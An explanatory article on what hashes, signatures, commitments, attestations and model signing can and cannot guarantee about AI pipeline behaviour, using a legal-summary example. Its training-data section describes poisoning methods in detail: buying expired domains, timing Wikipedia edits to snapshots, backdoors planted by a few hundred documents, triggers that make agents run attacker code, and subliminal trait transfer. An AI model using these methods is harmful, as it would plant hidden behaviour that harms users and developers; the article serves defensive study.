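# Integrity checks on the inputs and outputs of AI pipeline steps, and what they can guarantee about model behaviour

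## What a check on a pipeline step can establish

An AI pipeline is the chain of operations that collects data, trains a model on them, packages the model, feeds it prompts and passes its outputs to people or other programs. At each hand-over, a file or message passes from one operation to the next, and often from one company to another. An engineer can add an integrity check there to test whether what arrived is what should have arrived. Most of these checks come from ordinary software distribution. They examine files and messages, but the people who rely on a model care about its behaviour, and how much the checks show about that behaviour varies a good deal from check to check.

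Few users could do without such checks, because an AI system can depend on far more code than any user will read. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that could together make up one AI system, and counts 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code in the software beneath them.

### The pipeline as a series of steps

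We can write each step as y = f(x), where x is the input, y is the output and f is the operation. The operation consists of program code and, if the step runs a model, the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

A legal publisher might collect court judgments, fine-tune a language model on them (continue training an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of texts), and then use the tuned model to summarise new judgments for a database.

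| Step | Input x | Operation f | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Judgments on court websites, summaries by the publisher's editors | Download and cleaning code | Training set |
| Fine-tune | Training set, base model from another company | Training code | Tuned weights |
| Summarise | A new judgment, the prompt, the settings | Inference code and tuned weights | A database record with case number, outcome and summary |

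The tuned weights are both the output of fine-tuning and part of the operation in summarising. A fault in them affects every record the service writes afterwards, even if nothing is wrong with the inference code or the incoming judgments.

The formula does not quite hold in two cases. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same judgment can yield different summaries unless x also includes the random seed. Training is even harder to reproduce. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the scheduling of work on graphics chips and the rounding of numbers introduce small variations that compound over millions of updates, so two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines end with different weights. An auditor who reruns the publisher's cleaning code can therefore expect an identical file, but rerunning the fine-tuning would produce a different file even if everyone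 had been honest.

Cesarano and Monperrus also distinguish files in which the behaviour is written out, such as scripts and prompt templates, from trained weights. A reviewer can work out what a script will do by reading it, but can't work out what a model will do just by inspecting its weights.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, which programmers write as 64 characters. The value for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same value, and OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* notes that changing one letter or pixel produces a completely different one. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice equal hashes mean equal files. Unequal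 hashes show only that the files differ, whether by a stray space or a reversed verdict.

A comparison also needs a trustworthy reference value. In *Caleta* (2026), a design for keeping records of language models that run on a user's own machine, the security of a hash comparison depends on how the user obtained the expected hash. If the publisher downloads the base model and its hash from the same web page, an intruder who controls the page can replace both.

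A digital signature deals with that problem by tying the hash to a key. The signer hashes the file and computes the signature from the hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual standard of security, which is that an attacker who has seen many signed messages still cannot feasibly compute a valid signature for a new one. Attributing the file to a company also requires that the public key belongs to that company and that the company has kept its private key secret, neither of which the mathematics can guarantee.

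Recent findings give some reason to doubt the mathematics behind these checks. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and report that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days earlier the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use, a family that includes signatures but not hashes. The agency did not specify which systems the discoveries affect, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*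 (Paoletto, 2026). Separate research that Anthropic released the same week weakened the mathematical case for ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum signature standards, though Otto adds that the company found no practical break. A publisher who expects to load today's signed weights in five years should plan to re-sign them with a newer algorithm.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data in advance. Balan and colleagues say it must reveal nothing about the data, and its owner must not be able to open it to different data later. The publisher could commit to its training set on the day of training and show the set to a regulator a year later. The regulator could then confirm that nobody had swapped it. A simple construction hashes the data together with a long random string. Without the random string, an outsider could discover short data, such as a one-word verdict, by hashing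 guesses until one matched.

If a training set had only a single hash over the whole set, the regulator would need every document to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each document, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. In the tree below, H is the hash function and D1 to D4 are four judgments. Someone has altered D3, and an asterisk marks each value that changes as a result.

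```
                     root* = H(h12, h34*)
                    /                    \
          h12 = H(h1, h2)           h34* = H(h3*, h4)
           /          \              /            \
     h1 = H(D1)   h2 = H(D2)   h3* = H(D3*)   h4 = H(D4)
```

Changing D3 changes h3, h34 and the root, but not h1, h2, h4 or h12. Anyone who holds the old root will notice the change. To show that the original D3 belonged to the set, the publisher supplies D3, h4 and h12. The regulator hashes D3, combines the result with h4, combines that with h12, and compares the final result with the old root. For a set of about a million documents, the publisher needs to supply only twenty such hashes.

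An attestation is a signed statement by a build system or a chip about what it ran or observed. After fine-tuning, for example, the publisher's training system might sign a statement that code with one hash ran on a training set with a certain root and produced weights with another hash. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a version for models that customers reach over the internet. The server returns its answer with a signed object that ties a hash of the request to a hash of the answer. Both sides first convert the messages to one standard form, because differences in spacing would change the hashes. When the answer arrives in pieces, the server numbers and hashes each piece and adds it to a running chain that starts from the request, so dropping, inserting or reordering a piece changes the final value.

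Guan notes that the attestation shows the customer only that a particular signer, who may be dishonest, vouched for a particular pairing of request and answer. The answer may still be false or have come from a different set of weights, and the server may have added a hidden prompt.

### Four questions

A check on a step may answer any of four questions:

1. Are these the same bytes?
2. Did they come from the named source?
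3. Did the declared computation run on them?
4. Does the result do what its users wanted?

Hashes can show whether bytes have changed, and signatures can show where they came from. Checking the computation is harder because a signature covers fixed bytes, and a pipeline step changes them. Balan and colleagues give the example of a camera that signs each photograph. Once an editor crops the picture, the camera's signature no longer matches it. The editing program can sign the cropped version, but the viewer then has to trust that program.

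There are three ways to check that a step ran as stated. The checker can rerun the step, if it is repeatable and the checker may see the inputs. The checker can accept an attestation, which means trusting whoever signed it. Or the checker can ask for a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a stated computation ran correctly, which keeps chosen inputs secret. Balan and colleagues want every step to have such a proof, and each proof to incorporate the commitments from the previous step, so that a user could trace an answer back to the raw data. In 2025 they knew of no pipeline that had linked all its steps in this way.

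Now suppose the publisher has every check in place. A court issues a judgment that dismisses an appeal on liability and allows it on costs. The court signs the document, and its hash matches on arrival. The hash of the tuned weights on the server matches the one the training system recorded. A valid proof shows that these weights and this code ran on this judgment. The record that reaches the database still reads "appeal allowed", which will mislead the publisher's customers about who won. Together, the checks establish that the model produced this summary from the authentic judgment, but not that the summary is correct.

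Better protection of the inputs would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with them. Research on structured transparency looks for ways to use sensitive data without exposing them, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* lists input verification and output verification as separate components. OpenMined uses audits and tests to check outputs. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a design for enforcing claims about how a model was trained and released, says that subtle backdoors (hidden behaviour planted by a model's maker) may need task-specific validation. Balan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a proof of training can still be biased.

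File checks do have a bearing on behaviour. Suppose the publisher's editors compared 500 of the model's summaries with the judgments and found four wrong outcomes. That result describes one particular f. A matching hash on the server lets the publisher apply the result to the model in service. Without it, the editors might have tested a different model. The hash has to cover more than the weights, because Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the software which runs a model can alter its numerical results while the weights stay the same. A hash of the weights alone therefore identifies only part of f. No hash can show that next year's judgments will resemble the 500 that the editors read.

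### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. In 1984 Barry Boehm described verification as answering the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as answering "Am I building the right product?" Pezze and Young's textbook describes verification as checking that descriptions of a system agree with one another and with the code, and validation as trying to judge whether the system serves its actual purpose.

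Checks of bytes, source and computation are all verification, because each compares something with an exact reference: a hash, a key or a program. An output can also be verified against users' wishes, but somebody must first write those wishes down as a specification, an exact statement of what the output must satisfy, and that statement may be wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) finds that traditional verification tools are good at showing that a program meets its specification but of limited help in judging whether the specification captures what its author meant.

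One more line repairs the specification for sorting, but no such line would repair the publisher's. The publisher can demand that each record carry a valid case number, an outcome from a fixed list and a summary of fewer than 200 words. A program can check all of that, but a summary that reads only "appeal allowed" would pass. The publisher wants a summary that contains nothing false and leaves out nothing that matters. What matters depends on the reader, since a costs lawyer and a journalist will want different things from the same judgment. Checking whether a sentence is faithful to forty pages of legal reasoning requires understanding the text, and the publisher bought a language model because it had no simpler program that could do that. A second model could grade the summaries, but then somebody has to specify what counts as correct grading.

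Some of this difficulty predates AI. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter that works from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, treats what software "is intended to do" as an informal notion. Engineers capture as much of it as they can in the requirements, but part of it must remain informal. Requirements capture less of it for language models, because these models take almost any text as input and perform tasks that nobody listed beforehand. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, notes that people express safety requirements in ordinary language, while using formal languages requires experts. It found no system that turns ambiguous wishes into a correct and complete formal specification across open-ended tasks.

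Some developers train their models on a written constitution, a set of principles in plain language. The survey criticises this approach because the principles have no formal meaning. Two of them may conflict, and nobody can prove that a model complies with any of them. Formalising too hastily is also risky, because a proof that a model meets a faulty description of the task gives false assurance.

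### Who or what went wrong

The false "appeal allowed" could have reached the database in several ways. An intruder might have edited the judgment on its way from the court. The company that supplied the base model might have sold a doctored one. Or the model might have misread a split decision. The database record would look the same in each case, but different checks apply to each.

Hashes and signatures work very well against an outsider who tampers with files in storage or in transit, provided the checker got the expected hash or the public key through a channel the outsider does not control.

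Hashes and signatures do much less against a supplier who cheats, because the supplier computes the hash and holds the key. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that could run hostile code on any machine that loaded them. A hash published with such a file would have matched it. An outsider who takes over a legitimate training cluster can likewise produce a model with a backdoor and a valid chain of attestations. Rerunning the training and comparing hashes will not expose the fraud, because training does not repeat exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that frameworks for signed build records shift trust from the file to whoever attests to it. A customer who distrusts the supplier needs evidence that the supplier cannot produce alone, such as a proof of the computation, an attestation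 from another company's chip, or the customer's own tests.

Suppliers also make honest mistakes. A common way to fine-tune a model with less computation is to train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the exact base model it was trained on. If the publisher updates the base model but keeps the old adapter, both files pass their hash and signature checks, but the combined model doesn't work correctly. Ordinary software tends to crash when its parts are incompatible, but AI systems, as Cesarano and Monperrus observe, tend to keep running and return plausible results.

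The remaining case is a genuine model that behaves badly, with no intruder and no dishonest or careless supplier in the pipeline. The publisher has the model it ordered, from the company it chose, running the code it approved, but the model gets split decisions wrong. Integrity checks can establish that the editors are examining the right model. To find the error, the editors have to compare the summaries with the judgments.

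## Training data: hashes against swapped files, and poison that hashes miss

The legal publisher collects its judgments from known courts, but developers of large models gather billions of pages and pictures from the open web, where a page's owner can change it at any time. Poisoning is adding or altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not want.

Earlier research on poisoning mostly examined the damage an attacker could do if they could already edit the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to insert poisoned data. Checking hashes completely prevents one of them but doesn't help against the other.

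### Buying a share of a dataset

For many large image datasets, the maintainer publishes only an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. LAION-5B lists five billion images this way. Storing the images centrally would take several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies can raise privacy and copyright problems.

The index is fixed at publication, but the files at its addresses can change. A maintainer may have seen a photograph of a dog at some address in 2021, and a user may download something else from it in 2023. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this difference split-view poisoning. The simplest method is to buy expired domain names. When a website owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can take it over and serve new files from every old address under it. The buyer can't alter the captions, because they are stored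 in the index.

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. They then ranked the domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset they could buy for $1,000. They later added three datasets from 2023.

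| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
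| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

An attacker could have bought 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. Older datasets are generally more exposed, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because its makers had taken almost a year to collect it and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

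An attacker needs even less than these small shares. Carlini and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the total. They left the captions unchanged, as a real attacker would have to. The model then put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. Attacks meant to get an image flagged as unsafe for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

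Carlini and colleagues also bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. One domain in CC-3M had a new owner and different pictures, and was serving advertisements.

### Checking each picture against a hash

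The defence against split-view poisoning works as follows:

1. When the maintainer first collects a picture, a program computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. The maintainer publishes the hash in the index, next to the address and the caption.
3. A user's download program later fetches whatever the address now serves, and hashes it.
4. If the two hashes match, the program keeps the picture. If they differ, it throws the picture away.

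Someone who buys an expired domain can't make a different picture that matches the old hash, so the swap fails. This assumes that the maintainer is honest and that users receive the real index. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing indexes in a public log so that a maintainer can't secretly give different indexes to different users.

Hashes also help only if someone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download program. The three datasets from 2023 were still released without hashes.

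The defence discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures that CC-3M listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million, about 62% of what remained. Carlini and colleagues found little sign of tampering in this dataset, so most of the mismatches probably come from websites resizing, cropping or re-encoding their own pictures.

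A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for pictures that look alike, would keep more of the pictures. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches, so using them brings back much of the original problem.

Hashing the pictures also leaves the labels unprotected. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers a whole training example:

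leaf = SHA-256(example ID, label, hash of the recording, hash of the processed recording)

Someone signs the root once the dataset is ready. Before training starts, the training program recomputes the root from its files and stops if the result differs from the signed one. Changing even one label would change the root.

Dahme tested the attack on a small model that identifies vehicles by their sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, made the model mistake 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings, so missing every truck would lower accuracy by less than three percentage points. The 0.5% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, since those 48 recordings were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set. Checking the data against the signed root would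 reveal any labels changed after signing. But if the person who labelled the recordings had called those trucks cars from the start, the root would cover the wrong labels and the check would pass.

### Bad edits inside a genuine snapshot

The other attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, front-running, depends on timing. Wikipedia forbids automated programs from copying the live site, so developers train on the snapshots it publishes. It takes a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

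An attacker can predict that moment. The program works through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a nearly constant speed, and Wikipedia publishes its starting time. If the program reached an article five hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Most of these predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined them with records of how long volunteers took to undo past edits, and estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Their median was higher than the English figure, at 8.2%, partly because the program gets through a smaller encyclopedia at a more predictable pace. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they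 concede that blocked accounts and edit limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

A hash would not detect this attack. Wikipedia could hash its snapshot, and every developer could confirm that they had received the file Wikipedia released. That file would still contain the false edit, because the attacker made the edit before Wikipedia computed the hash.

The remedy is to force the attacker to keep the edit in place for longer. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a full day. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a false edit made at a random moment would miss the snapshot in roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also delay releasing each snapshot and first apply corrections from trusted moderators. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits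 caught from 50% to 90%. Both methods depend on a moderator recognising the edit as bad. An attacker can pick articles that few people watch, or make changes that look fine to a human reader and affect only the model.

Common Crawl, a vast public collection of copied web pages, has no moderators. Its pages change constantly, and no trusted original exists to compare them with.

### A few hundred documents

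Until recently, the size of such collections seemed to offer some protection, because researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs 0.1% of the text, someone attacking a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) has to write 260 million of them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model's training text included more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest's. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also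 varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

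The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

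Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and 13 billion parameters is small for a language model. Souly and colleagues inserted the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed pages full of random text. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

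Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that behaviour planted by poisoned pretraining data can survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The most effective poison was text that looked like ordinary technical writing and explained the trigger. When the trigger was a kind of file path that might well appear on a particular company's machines, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure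 for the largest model was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary capability tests.

That experiment used 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues' attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. It is therefore too early to say that 250 documents would plant a dangerous behaviour in a finished agent, but one person could clearly produce that much text. A hash would not flag the text if the attacker had published the pages before the crawler collected them.

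### Traits that pass through filtered data

In all of these attacks, a careful enough reader could in principle find something wrong with the poisoned items. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case where this seems impossible, which they called subliminal learning and published in *Nature* in 2026. It arises in distillation, where developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

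In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, fine-tuned student models on the remaining numbers, and asked the students for their favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers trained to misbehave also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model.

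Other researchers have since reproduced it, with uneven results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) compared each student with a control student trained on data from a teacher without the preference. In one case with the Chinese model Qwen, the student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favoured dogs, elephants or tigers became less likely to name those animals. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the European model Ministral. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

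Paraphrased text can transmit a teacher model's preferences, as numbers can. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. A teacher with a preference for dolphins raised its student's preference for them by 19 points. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins instead, the student's preference still rose by 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds eight more tasks, including summarisation, where a preference for whales transferred almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. It also introduces a method for detecting and preventing the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

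How can numbers carry a love of owls? Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. While a model processes text, it holds intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, a steering vector, can push the model's behaviour in a particular direction. Blank and colleagues computed such a vector for each teacher:

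teacher vector = average of (activations with the instruction to love cats − activations with a neutral instruction)

As a student trained on the teacher's number lists, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students picked up almost none of the trait. When they added the vector without the instruction, the students acquired the trait.

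This would also explain why the base model matters. In any one model, the vector for loving cats also happens to slightly affect which numbers the model chooses. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of cats. A different model represents cats differently, so training it on the same numbers doesn't have that effect.

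Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the danger is smaller than it looks. LoRA is the usual method for training adapters, the small files of extra weights that the publisher might use for its summaries. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the adapter's size and disappears when training adjusts all of the model's weights. It also depends on the prompt. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the same background instructions as in training, but 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% before any training. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with adapters. But many companies fine-tune with adapters. And Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's methods, so outsiders can't tell whether those results had the same cause.

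The trait doesn't seem to grow stronger as it passes from model to model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows models through several generations of students, reports that seven traits faded or held steady, and that in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying variant, in which poisoned data worked across different model families and survived eleven defences. However, the strength of the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned data, rather than on the number of poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues found.

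Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that generated it. If the publisher bought 10,000 machine-written summaries to train on, it would want to identify the model that wrote them and test that model directly, as well as read the summaries.

### What the official guidance would stop

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on protecting training data, jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

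NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten practices, three of which deal directly with integrity: using reliable sources and recording the data's path in a signed log that nobody can rewrite; checking hashes whenever data have been stored or moved; and having a named person sign each revision with a quantum-resistant signature. The other seven cover trusted computing systems, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. Together, these practices would help considerably against an intruder who changes labels on a company's own server, but much less against poison already in the data when the company collected them.

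For that, the agencies give separate advice on datasets from the web. They wrote it before either Souly and colleagues or Cloud and colleagues published their experiments, so the last two columns below apply those experiments to the agencies' advice.

| Check | Swapped pictures | Edits before a snapshot | Poisoned pages in a crawl | Traits in a model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish hashes and check them at download | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
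| Maintainer re-downloads and reviews changed items | Catches some, late | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Random snapshot order, or a delay for review | No effect | Stops most obvious vandalism | No effect | No effect |
| Trust only content that many websites carry | Raises the cost | Little effect | Raises the cost, loses original text | No effect |
| Filter out anomalies | May catch some | May catch some | Likelier to catch gibberish than plausible prose | Content filters failed |
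| Signed record of sources | Helps trace it afterwards | Helps trace it afterwards | Helps trace it afterwards | Helps if it names the teacher model |

The agencies note that web crawls have no original version to hash, and they advise organisations that can't examine crawled data properly not to use it for now. They also suggest trusting only data that appears on many websites. This suits pairs of pictures and captions better than text, because most good writing appears in only one place.

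The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them, so that the model forgets them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues undermine this advice, because twenty times as much clean text did not dilute the effect of 250 poisoned documents. Further clean training after the poisoning did weaken one backdoor, so the order may matter more than the amount.

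A company that buys a finished model can't run any of these checks on its training data. The NSA advises such buyers to ask the developer to certify that the data contained no known compromised material. A developer could honestly certify this for a web crawl containing 250 poisoned pages if nobody had found them.

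## Signed model files, and a model that turns harmful when compressed

A company that buys a finished model can check that its files are the ones the developer released, even though it can't check the training data. A language model usually arrives as a directory, with the weights in the largest files and the settings and tokenizer in smaller ones. The tokenizer splits text into the tokens that the model reads. An intruder could do damage by altering any of these files, so the publisher needs to protect the whole directory.

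### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software industry body, has a standard format for this purpose, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's signing program hashes every file in the directory.
2. It writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
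4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
5. The recipient's program hashes every file again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key.

A manifest might contain entries like these (the hashes are invented and shortened):

```
config.json              5d41...
tokenizer.json           a87f...
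weights-1.safetensors    0c9e...
weights-2.safetensors    e3b7...
```

If an intruder changes one weight in the last file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder also changes the hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches the manifest. Signing the files as a unit also guards against some honest mistakes. If the legal publisher signs its base model and adapter together, and someone later updates the base model but keeps the old adapter, the check will fail.

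The format works with several kinds of key. A company that uses a long-term private key has to keep it secret for years, and anyone who steals it can sign models in the company's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, offers "keyless" signing, in which the publisher has no long-term key to protect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this as the default for models:

1. A developer, or the automated job that trained the model, logs in through an identity provider.
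2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity. It expires soon afterwards, leaving just enough time to sign one model.
3. The signing program signs the model and enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The publisher uploads the certificate with the model, along with a proof that the log contains the entry.

A user can check all this years later, because the log entry remains after the certificate expires. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise an attacker could sign a doctored model under their own name, and the signature would be valid. The log also helps against dishonest employees, because anyone who secretly signs a model as the company leaves a public record, though the company has to watch the log to notice.

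### Who signs, who checks and how long it takes

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NGC was the first major model hub to offer signatures. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature covers whatever came out of training, including any backdoor already in the model.

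NVIDIA's packaged model servers automatically compare checksums when they download a model, but customers have to check the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to find the exact version; download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate; and run the checking program. All three downloads come from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so a careful customer would compare the certificate with one obtained earlier.

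Few developers seem to make such checks. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models, in 5,040 projects. They then extracted the most common patterns in how 1,156 Python files handled flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check on where the model came from. Some developers had switched on a setting that allows code from the model's repository to run on their machine.

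This method picks out common patterns, so it could miss a few careful projects, and some companies may verify models before their code loads them. People who use flagged models are probably also less careful than average. But if checking were routine, this method should have found some sign of it.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100-gigabyte model. That delay hardly matters for a single download, but it is a practical obstacle if a company wants to check the model every time a server starts. Adding processors doesn't help, because each step of an ordinary hash function needs the result of the one before.

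*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) avoids this by hashing the model on the graphics chip that will run it. The program cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at the same time, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. The version of *Sentry* that was usually fastest was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, depending on the model and hash function. The gains were smallest for SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for computing it. *Sentry* can also record a hash for each layer, so an auditor can confirm that fine-tuning changed only the layers it was supposed to change.

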